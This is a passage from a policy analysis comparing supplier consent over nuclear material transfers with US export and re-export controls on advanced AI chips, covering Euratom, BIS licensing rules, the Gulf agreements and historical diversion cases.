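In the longest-running of the four examples, an office makes the decisions rather than a committee. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a Supply Agency with the exclusive right to conclude contracts to supply uranium, plutonium and other nuclear materials to users in the Community. The agency also has the first option to buy what producers there make. The treaty's stated purpose is equal access, so that a power company in a small country can get fuel on the same terms as one in a large country.

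In practice, a power company negotiates its own contract and sends it to the Agency to sign. The contract is not valid until the Agency signs it, so the Agency can block it by not responding. The Agency's Director-General decides on individual contracts, and the member states do not vote on them. The European Commission supervises the Agency and can give it directions and veto its decisions. A dissatisfied company can appeal to the Commission, which has one month to decide, and then go to court.

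These appeals have limited the Agency's power to block by doing nothing. In the early 1990s the Portuguese uranium producer ENU could not sell its output and asked the Commission to intervene. The Commission did not decide, and in 1993 the European Court of Justice ruled that its failure to act was unlawful. The other three bodies gave sellers no comparable way to challenge a failure to decide.

The Agency can also use its signature to pursue a policy. When the operator of a German nuclear power station submitted a contract for cheap uranium in late 1993, the Agency's rules gave it ten working days to respond. It eventually signed, on condition that the uranium did not come from the former Soviet Union, because it wanted to limit Europe's dependence on that source. The operator sued and lost, in 1997 and again on appeal in 1999. The courts allowed the Agency wide discretion over supply policy.

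Outright refusals seem to be rare, but counting them would miss cases like this one, where the Agency signed a contract on terms the buyer did not want. In May 2025 the Commission announced that it would propose restrictions on new contracts for Russian nuclear material that need the Agency's signature. A body that exists to give European users equal access can thus be used against an outside supplier.

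The treaty also requires a producer to get the Commission's authorisation before selling ores and other source materials outside the Community. The Commission may not authorise a sale unless the recipients convince it that the Community's general interests are safe. Plutonium and enriched uranium can leave the Community only through the Agency. Parties to a contract for processing material, such as enriching a customer's uranium, generally only have to notify the Agency. So even this strong system requires consent only for changes of supply and accepts notice for some other dealings.

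### Silence and disagreement

The two UN bodies treated a request as approved if they did not respond to it, but as refused if their members could not agree.

| Power | If nobody responds | If officials or members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA approval of reprocessing methods | B waits | A majority of the Board decides |
| IAEA demand for surplus plutonium | B keeps it | B keeps it unless a majority of the Board votes for deposit |
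| IAEA clearance of transfers under paragraph 28 | The material stays in B | The rule does not prescribe a vote |
| Iran procurement channel | The sale goes ahead | One objection blocks it |
| Iraq sanctions committee | The sale goes ahead | One hold blocks it until the member lifts it |
| Euratom Supply Agency | The contract is not valid | The Director-General decides, subject to the Commission and the courts |

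Of the powers discussed here, only the IAEA's power to demand plutonium requires agreement before the body can interfere, and it went unused. Any member of the Security Council's Iraq sanctions committee could block goods alone, and members held up billions of dollars' worth. The voting rule explains only part of this difference, because Iraq could not withdraw from the sanctions, whereas a state with a large plutonium programme could decline to join a deposit scheme. Still, the Security Council's experience suggests that members will use a power to block if they can do so alone.

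Requiring unanimous approval also weakens the case for a common body. If A belongs to such a body, it keeps its veto over the fuel it sold and gains a veto over fuel sold by other members. B gets no protection from A's self-interest and has more governments to satisfy. Powerful suppliers may have been able to accept the Iran channel because they kept their own national controls and permanent members of the Security Council could not be overruled.

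Majority voting, or a decision by an independent office, would come closer to one rule for all. A would then have to accept that the body could approve a transfer A wanted to stop. The IAEA's paragraph 28 avoids that conflict by leaving A's bilateral consent rights intact, so B needs both clearance from the Agency and permission from A. Euratom's members went further and gave up control over individual supply contracts, but they did so within a community that had common courts and a common market. None of the four bodies could order an unwilling outside supplier to let its material go to C.

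## How the United States controls the re-export of AI chips

No international body clears shipments of AI chips. A company in state B that wants to sell its chips to a buyer in state C may need a licence from BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control office, even if neither government has promised the United States anything. BIS can also change its conditions long after the first sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that extends licensing to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule can apply to chips that were already in place.

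### How American law follows a chip

An item made in the United States is subject to BIS's Export Administration Regulations wherever it goes. A foreign-made item can also be subject to them, either because it contains more than a small share of controlled American parts or because its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The second ground is known as the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this rule can cover a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, that never passes through the United States.

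The United States needs re-export controls for AI chips because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan. A server maker there can ship finished servers straight to a data centre in Malaysia, which may sell them to a buyer in Japan five years later. American law applies to both shipments. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a covered chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

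The regulations apply to exports, re-exports and "transfers (in-country)", which are changes in a chip's user or use within one foreign country. BIS usually covers all three with a single licence requirement. By contrast, a nuclear supplier that wants a say over what B does within its own borders has to negotiate separate clauses on reprocessing and storage.

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance per unit of area, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

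Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send covered chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply "restricted companies" anywhere in the world, meaning companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

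The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence to sell a thousand used H100s to an Indonesian bank. It also needs one to sell them to another Malaysian company, because the rule covers transfers within each of the five countries. It can sell them to a Japanese university without a licence, unless a restricted company is behind the purchase or the planned use.

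The same rule also now requires a chip maker to get a licence before delivering certain advanced chips if their designer is not "approved" or "authorized" under BIS's rules. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized". A Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence before it can deliver chips designed by an Israeli company.

### A licence instead of a promise

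The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power over these transfers. It binds companies directly and does not rely on a promise from B's government, as nuclear consent does. A company in B that re-exports chips without a licence breaks American law but may not break B's laws, and B's customs officers may have no duty to stop the shipment.

This gives the United States more freedom than it has as a nuclear supplier. BIS does not have to negotiate with B, and the Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments. BIS can also add conditions to goods that have already been exported, whereas the United States could not add conditions to Japan's used fuel without reopening their agreement.

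As a result, chip buyers have less certainty than nuclear buyers. Japan has had the same nuclear terms since 1988. A Malaysian company that began planning a data centre in 2024 needed no licence for its chips at first. In January 2025 it faced a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the requirement. Since November 2026 the company has needed a licence.

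BIS's sanctions also fall mainly on companies. It can fine them or put them on its Entity List, which cuts them off from many American goods. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that under the November rule, the Commerce Department will also look for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions.

American chip law does use some promises, but they come from companies. One licence exception for technology and software requires a written assurance about re-exports of products made with that technology or software, much like the NSG's dual-use guidelines. Under the November rule, anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient that switching the chips to a restricted use later will need BIS's permission.

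### The worldwide licence that BIS did not enforce

The Biden administration came closest to requiring American consent everywhere. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country, with exemptions that depended on the country's tier. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were generally free of the restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo, and Macau, could not get the chips. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could receive.

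Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists exceptions for small orders and for the manufacturing supply chain, among others. Data-centre operators could also apply for advance approval to build in many countries, or in a single country up to a national limit.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training, if the developer kept them private and the training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad. This extension is the closest chip law has come to the nuclear conditions on plutonium made with supplied fuel, because a company in B could have needed American permission to send C a model that the company had trained itself.

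Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that the rule would keep the most advanced technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said the bureaucracy would squander America's lead without improving US security.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, BIS said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rescission took another eighteen months. During that time, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS applied it only where earlier rules had required a licence. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2026 that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress and the head of the GAO that this enforcement policy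 required. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers, the exception for small orders and the control on model weights.

### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The long delay created doubt about an older rule. Since 17 November 2023, BIS had required a licence to supply advanced chips to restricted companies anywhere, so a Chinese firm could not get around the controls by having chips delivered to its subsidiary in Singapore. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion rule moved this requirement into the new worldwide licence. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, exporters could wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

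In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS said that the licence requirement still applied, because it was older than the AI Diffusion rule and the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that servers containing the chips also needed a licence, but that "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define the term.

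The guidance gives no figure for the chips that reached Chinese subsidiaries while exporters were unsure. Individual buyers in the region can make large purchases. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. That figure covers all its reported purchases, so it is not an estimate of the chips that reached Chinese subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips to China.

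### Direct sales to China are easier than re-exports

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling chips to China, but only for direct exports. Applications had previously faced a presumption of denial. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now decides case by case on shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau if the chips are no more powerful than roughly Nvidia's H200 (a total processing performance, or TPP, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second). Re-exports of the same chips still face a presumption of denial, so BIS may approve an H200 shipped from California to Shanghai but will normally refuse one shipped there from a warehouse in Malaysia.

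The conditions of sale explain much of the difference. An independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment in the United States. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

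BIS can check most of this more easily when the goods pass through the United States, even if they come from a factory in Taiwan. A pallet in Malaysia may already have had several owners. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued more broadly for the policy in a press release (BIS, 2026), saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

The presumption of denial also applies to exports to Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get H200s for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Singapore. This makes sense if BIS wants all sales to go through one supervised route. It is harder to defend if the worry is what Chinese companies will do with the chips, since they could train the same models in either city.

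### When a rented chip counts as transferred

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the newest chips could often rent them. An engineer in Shanghai could, for example, send data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that training models for restricted companies could be a sign of work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which other controls cover.

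The November rule deals with rental by controlling the hardware. A supplier in any country needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If a data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. This is closer to nuclear consent for reprocessing than to consent for a retransfer, because it controls what B does with goods it keeps.

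Operators that already provide this much computing to restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date. BIS will review applications case by case. BIS exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as in online shops, if someone reports the arrangement to the agency.

WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low", since the AI Diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence as a small order. We can also compare it with the 10²⁶ operations at which that rule began to control models. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need

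10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than ten years, to train one such model. A cluster just under the threshold is therefore no use for training the largest models, though it can run existing ones and train smaller ones.

A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips at each of ten data centres. BIS counts the sites together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work as a single pool. Otherwise, each site seems to get its own count. The company could then hardly train one large model across the sites, but it could use all ten to serve a chatbot to millions of users.

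The rule depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. A supplier must collect information on how a data centre screens its customers and whether restricted companies own or control any of those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. The supplier must also consider whether permitted customers may be training models for a Chinese company. A similar rule in nuclear trade would require a fuel supplier to know who buys electricity from its customer's customers.

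BIS also says its older rule already covered some rentals. In its view, chips were "for" a restricted company if that company bought them through somebody else or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that read the rule more narrowly and broke it to report themselves.

It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority for all this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote use. The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule. A company challenging the rule could ask why BIS had wanted a new statute if the existing one was enough. BIS's best answer is probably that it is licensing hardware for a particular use, as export controls have long done, rather than licensing the sale of computing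 time. That answer is stronger for new shipments, which the supplier can hold back, than for chips that a foreign operator had already installed.

The administration was divided. BIS's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

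### The Gulf agreements and government assurances

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got something close to advance consent. It agreed a framework for cooperation on AI with the United States in May 2025, and BIS adapted its regulations in July 2026 through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Chips bound for the UAE still generally need a licence, but buyers on an approved list can receive them without one. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list covers the Emirati government's agencies, eight American technology companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42.

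The two Emirati companies have only provisional approval. If they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. BIS decides on other applicants within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Core42 could pass chips to Microsoft's subsidiary in the UAE without a licence, but it would need one to sell them to an Emirati bank. If it sent them to another country, the rules for that country would apply. Controls on particular users and uses still apply to approved companies, so Core42 cannot freely rent large clusters to Chinese companies.

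These limits on onward transfer come from American regulations. The preamble to the July rule credits the UAE with a "commitment to implementing effective export controls" and mentions a BIS officer stationed there, but it quotes no promise by the Emirati government to ask for American consent before a re-export. The framework may contain one, but a company's duty to get a licence does not depend on it.

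The July rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, however, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, and G42, subject to security and reporting conditions.

BIS had earlier tried a scheme closer to nuclear practice. From October 2024 it offered foreign data centres advance approval as "validated end users". Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reported that operators would have to disclose their customers, send reports and accept inspections by American officials, and that host governments might have to give assurances. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described the assurances as a requirement. The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme for data centres.

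A government's assurance does not now seem to be a general condition for receiving American chips. When BIS reviews licences for the five newly added countries, it considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Such an assurance might help a company's application, but the published criteria, as summarised by the National Law Review, do not require one.

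The table shows how the rules apply to the same chip, Nvidia's H200, on different routes as of December 2026.

| Route | Licence | BIS's policy |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States to a company in China | Needed | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| From Malaysia to the same company | Needed | Presumption of denial |
| From the United States to that company's subsidiary in Singapore | Needed | Presumption of denial |
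| To a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Needed | Case by case |
| To an American-owned data centre in Malaysia | Not needed | Monthly reports instead |
| To G42 in the UAE | Not needed until April 2027 | Every end user must be on the approved list |
| To a French data centre with no restricted customers | Not needed | None |
| To a French data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese companies | Needed | Case by case |

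### Licences, trusted buyers or location checks

People who want strict licensing argue that computing power is dangerous if the wrong people can use it, whoever owns the machines. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) summarises BIS's concerns as faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. The Commerce Department's statement on the rule, quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, says that remote arrangements in third countries should not be a way around existing restrictions. A licence requirement also lets BIS act on its doubts about a buyer, as supplier consent lets the supplier do in nuclear trade.

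Nvidia lobbied against the remote-access rule and argued that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but its argument does not depend on that. If foreign data centres move to other suppliers, BIS will lose its power to refuse and its information about who uses the chips.

A second approach is to approve trusted buyers in advance and require reports on shipments to them. BIS does this in the five newly added countries for recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. The supplier needs no licence but must report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month, listing the parties and their parents, the end users, the chip model and the quantity. BIS is therefore notified after the chips have shipped, and the deadline is much shorter than the one for routine nuclear inventory reports.

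The exemption uses ownership as a crude test of whether a company can be trusted. A Malaysian company must apply for a licence to import chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can import by filing a monthly report. In defence of this distinction, the United States can argue that it can prosecute an American parent company much more easily than a Malaysian one. Even with the exemption, American operators abroad need a licence to provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold.

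Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom. Singapore was still assessing the rule at the time. Governments in the region could reasonably complain of discrimination, as the Non-Aligned Movement does about nuclear trade, but their complaint would have a weaker legal basis because AI chips have no equivalent of Article IV of the NPT.

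Importing countries can try to earn easier treatment by monitoring their own data centres. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia could then compare these records with the supplier's reports, much as the IAEA compares two governments' accounts.

A third approach is to track the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would bar anyone from exporting, re-exporting or transferring covered chips that lack a way to verify their location. As introduced, it would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has gone to the wrong place or the wrong user, or that someone has tampered with it. The bill was still before Congress in March 2026.

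One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. The chip exchanges a signed message with a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Singapore and Shanghai are about 3,800 kilometres apart, so a message needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore not in Shanghai. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location, because network congestion may have caused the delay.

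The chip industry opposes making such checks compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips. Timing a message is simple in principle, but protecting the secret key that identifies the chip is harder when the owner has the hardware and plenty of time. A foreign buyer might also fear that a mechanism for reporting a chip's location could later do more.

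A location check shows BIS where a chip is but cannot stop a transfer, so BIS would still need licences to refuse transfers. It also would not detect remote use. If a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

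## Whether a power to refuse holds in practice

A right of consent is useful only if the supplier learns of a transfer and the buyer cares about the supplier's refusal. The surviving evidence is skewed towards failures, because a smuggled shipment can lead to a court case, while a buyer who is deterred from even requesting a transfer usually leaves no record.

### What the United States knew about its own uranium

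In 1992, Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 90 days to report where America's exports of highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more) had gone. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the documents behind the NRC's reply. Officials had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or about 7 per cent. The American figures matched the foreign partner's in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in 8 more the partner did not reply in time. The NRC told Congress that it was working on the mismatches, but GAO found no sign that anyone had updated the report in the following eighteen years.

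The other 93 per cent was not necessarily missing. Officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms was in reactor fuel from Germany, France and Japan, and that it was adequately protected. The audit therefore shows that the United States would have had trouble detecting a broken promise, but not that anyone broke one.

Most US agreements let Washington ask a partner what nuclear material it holds, but the agencies seldom asked. They compared records every year with only five partners, and officials admitted that they might not have accurate figures for the other 21. Among the five, Japan sent a 69-page annual report, while Euratom sent one page with a single total for all its member states. The American database recorded exports and whatever retransfers partners reported. If a partner shipped fuel to a third country without asking, the database would still show the fuel in the partner's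 country. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) repeats the auditors' warning that, without an inventory, the United States may not know whether it is receiving the notices it needs to exercise its rights of approval.

The three agencies responsible called full tracking unwarranted and impractical, according to the Arms Control Association. One reason was that if Australia had to report on the few sites where it keeps American material, the United States would in return have to report on hundreds of sites that hold Australian material. The agencies also relied on IAEA inspections. These are a reasonable safeguard against B building a bomb, since inspectors should notice when B's total falls short, but they do little to enforce consent because the IAEA's inventory does not show whose conditions apply to which material.

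The agencies later did some of what the auditors wanted. GAO records that the Department of Energy published a first inventory of American HEU abroad in June 2013. By June 2017, the department had begun a similar inventory of plutonium, which it expected to take years. The agencies did not set up a central database or extend site-by-site reporting.

American officials can visit foreign sites only if the host agrees. They made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that security met international guidelines on 27 and fell short on 21, with no result for the other 7. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified 11 sites that together held more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium and that no American team had visited in over twenty years. The State Department told GAO that year that it had not sought a right of access in new agreements because it did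 not think partners would accept one.

### How Norway found out about its heavy water

Norway's heavy water sales in the 1980s provide an example of a breach. In December 1983, a West German firm bought 15 tonnes of heavy water, and Germany had given the firm a certificate promising that the cargo would go to Germany. The plane flew from Oslo to Basel, took on another 6.8 tonnes of cargo and continued through Dubai to Bombay. In 1986, Norway sold 12.5 tonnes to Romania, which had promised not to re-export it without permission. These details come from *Norway's Heavy Water Scandals* (Aftenposten, 1988) by Gary Milhollin, whose Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control campaigned on the issue.

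Both cases became public in May 1988, and Norway's own controls do not seem to have uncovered either. The evidence on the German shipment included a flight plan in the Swiss air ministry's computers. Germany said it could not investigate because the water had never reached its borders. Milhollin publicised the diversions in Oslo, while WordDisk's *Arild Aspøy* gives much of the credit to a reporter at the newspaper *VG* and to the Norwegian Broadcasting Corporation. That November, a Norwegian prosecutor confirmed that the 15 tonnes had "ended up in Bombay" (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1988).

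The Romanian shipment took longer to trace. In May 1988, a Norwegian spokesman said that the reactors it was meant for had apparently not started up, and the Los Angeles Times reported allegations that Romania had resold the water to Israel. Romania would not say where it was. Its communist government fell in December 1989. By 1992, Norway had official Romanian records showing that the water had gone to India, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water*. It took Norway about six years to learn where Romania had sent the water, and it probably would not have found out without the revolution.

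India denied the allegations. In Down To Earth's *Absurd charge*, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission says that India had plenty of heavy water at the time and had a surplus of 500 tonnes when he spoke. The Wisconsin Project cites a 1988 Indian government audit that put production between 1978 and 1986 at about 190 tonnes. India needed about 600 tonnes for its four uninspected reactors. A surplus in the early 1990s does not contradict a shortage in 1983, and the Swiss and Romanian records seem to be stronger evidence than the denial.

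The case also shows that controls had some effect. India went to a smuggler because legitimate sellers would sell heavy water only if India accepted inspections of the reactors that used it. But Norway's water, 26 to 28 tonnes depending on the account, was less than 5 per cent of what the four reactors needed. The same broker supplied at least 80 tonnes of Soviet heavy water, and India was building its own plants. Perfect Norwegian controls would probably have inconvenienced the Indian programme without stopping it.

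### Getting the goods back

Norway asked India to return the heavy water, but announced in 1992 that it had no legal means to compel India to do so. Norway did a little better with Israel, which had bought 20 tonnes in 1959 and 1 tonne in 1970. Israel had promised to use the water peacefully and to let Norway inspect it. The Wisconsin Project's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water* describes how Israel refused inspections for more than three years, then agreed in April 1990 to sell back 10.5 tonnes. Norway never got to inspect the plutonium that Israel had made with the water.

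Officials told GAO that the United States had never demanded its material back under a cooperation agreement. Because the right of return applies in so few situations, the lack of demands is little evidence of whether a partner would comply. Norway's experience suggests that a supplier should expect to recover only what the buyer is willing to return.

A supplier can exert more pressure by withholding future deliveries. After India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, Canada set stricter terms for all its customers. It wanted a say over retransfers, reprocessing and enrichment above 20 per cent, including for uranium it had already contracted to sell. The European Community and Japan had not accepted the terms by the end of 1976, so in 1977 Canada stopped shipping uranium to these allies.

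Both reached agreement with Canada in about a year. The Europeans agreed in January 1978 to give Canada the main rights it wanted, but on reprocessing they accepted only provisional arrangements while an international study of the fuel cycle was under way. Japan also accepted the new conditions that year. The timing favored Canada, because uranium prices had risen to several times their 1973 level and a utility could not easily replace a large supplier.

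Canada's embargo worked on buyers who needed the uranium and had little reason to object to the embargo's purpose. Canada had also cut off India and Pakistan in 1976, with much less success. India went on building reactors to the Canadian design without Canadian help, and Pakistan learned to make fuel for its one Canadian-built reactor. The refusal raised the cost of nuclear power for both countries, but neither gave up its weapons programme.

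### The used fuel at Tarapur

The longest test of a refusal concerns two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their fuel for thirty years. India could reprocess the used fuel at home only if both governments determined that safeguards would work at the reprocessing plant. India built a plant at Tarapur and asked the United States to join in that determination, but it never did. Meanwhile, the IAEA applied safeguards to the American supplies under a three-way agreement in force since January 1971 (IAEA, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of India*).

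The 1978 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act then required full-scope safeguards for American exports, which India would not accept. In 1980, the NRC declined to license two more shipments for Tarapur, and President Carter overruled it. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipments proceed. In 1982, the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

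India and the United States now each had a case that the other had broken the agreement. India could say that Washington had promised fuel until 1993 and then stopped delivering it because of a law passed fifteen years after the deal. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) made the American case, arguing that India was already in breach because it claimed that after 1993 it could use the plutonium for anything, including weapons. The paper called for Washington to have France suspend deliveries until India gave up that claim.

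France did stop deliveries when the agreement ended in October 1993, but for a different reason. It had joined the NPT the year before and now wanted full-scope safeguards too, Business India (1993) reported. Some Indian officials thought this was a ploy to make India sign the treaty, according to India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*. In a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, India's Atomic Energy Commission said the expiry "automatically lifts Tarapur from international safeguards" and freed India to reprocess. An American official replied in the same report that India had no legal ground to do so even after the expiry.

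India did not act on its claim. In 1994, it signed a new safeguards agreement for Tarapur with the IAEA, and it planned to stretch its fuel supply with mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo* notes that the United States had neither taken back the used fuel nor conceded India's position. The fuel stayed in storage at Tarapur, and India included the store among the sites it offered for inspection under its 2008 safeguards agreement. There seems to be no public evidence that India has reprocessed the fuel. India eventually got advance American consent to reprocess in new, safeguarded plants.

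So India kept respecting the refusal after the agreement behind it had ended, the fuel supply that gave it force had stopped, and punishment was no longer a realistic threat. But India gave up little by complying. It was already getting plutonium for weapons from reactors without safeguards, so it did not need the Tarapur fuel, and using that fuel would have angered governments whose uranium it wanted. We cannot tell from Tarapur what India would have done if the fuel had been its only source of plutonium for weapons.

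The clearest evidence of a refusal that changed a government's plans comes from archives. In the mid-1970s, South Korea agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France while it was secretly working towards a nuclear weapon. American officials told Seoul that the purchase put its American reactors at risk, among other things, and South Korea dropped it in 1976. Outsiders saw little of this at the time. Similar pressure may explain why buyers never made some requests, but South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, and few buyers of nuclear fuel do.

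### Suppliers that sell without the conditions

Norway had a market for its heavy water partly because the United States was stricter. American heavy water came with inspection rights and Norwegian usually did not, so Norway could charge more. France bought about 150 tonnes from each. It put the American water into civilian reactors and used the Norwegian water in reactors that made material for its bombs. The American conditions held for every tonne the United States sold, but they did not stop France from getting heavy water for its weapons program.

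Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show how one supplier held up a common rule in the 1970s. In 1975, the British believed that four of the seven original members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group wanted to require full-scope safeguards from every buyer, and that two more would agree if France did. France would not, and the group published its guidelines without the rule. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods for its nuclear programme, but without a forum it took several years to coordinate controls with the other suppliers.

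The group adopted the rule in 1992 and set it aside for India in 2008. India has nuclear weapons and does not accept full-scope safeguards, but the United States wanted to trade with it. American law made an exemption for India depend on the group's consent, so the United States needed every member to agree, including several with misgivings. They agreed on 6 September 2008, after India promised to separate its civil and military sites, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

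The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving Forward on the US India Nuclear Deal* (2010) accuses the members of putting their diplomatic and commercial interests ahead of their non-proliferation duties. The charge has some force, since no smaller market outside the NPT has been offered such terms. But the embargo had limited India's electricity supply for years without persuading it to accept full-scope safeguards or disarm. In 2008, the year of the exception, India's reactors were running at only about half of capacity, largely for lack of uranium. Output recovered after imports from Russia, France and Kazakhstan began. The embargo had also been incomplete even before 2008. China supplied fuel for Tarapur in the mid-1990s, before it joined the group, and Russia did so in 2001 over the objections of nearly all the other members.

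China sold reactors to Pakistan without asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exception. When China joined the group in 2004, it was already committed to building a second reactor at Chashma, and the other members accepted this as an existing contract. China later said that the same earlier agreement covered a third and fourth reactor there, which the United States disputed. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and in December 2024 began a fifth at Chashma. Because the group decides by consensus, the other members could not approve a complaint against China or stop the sales.

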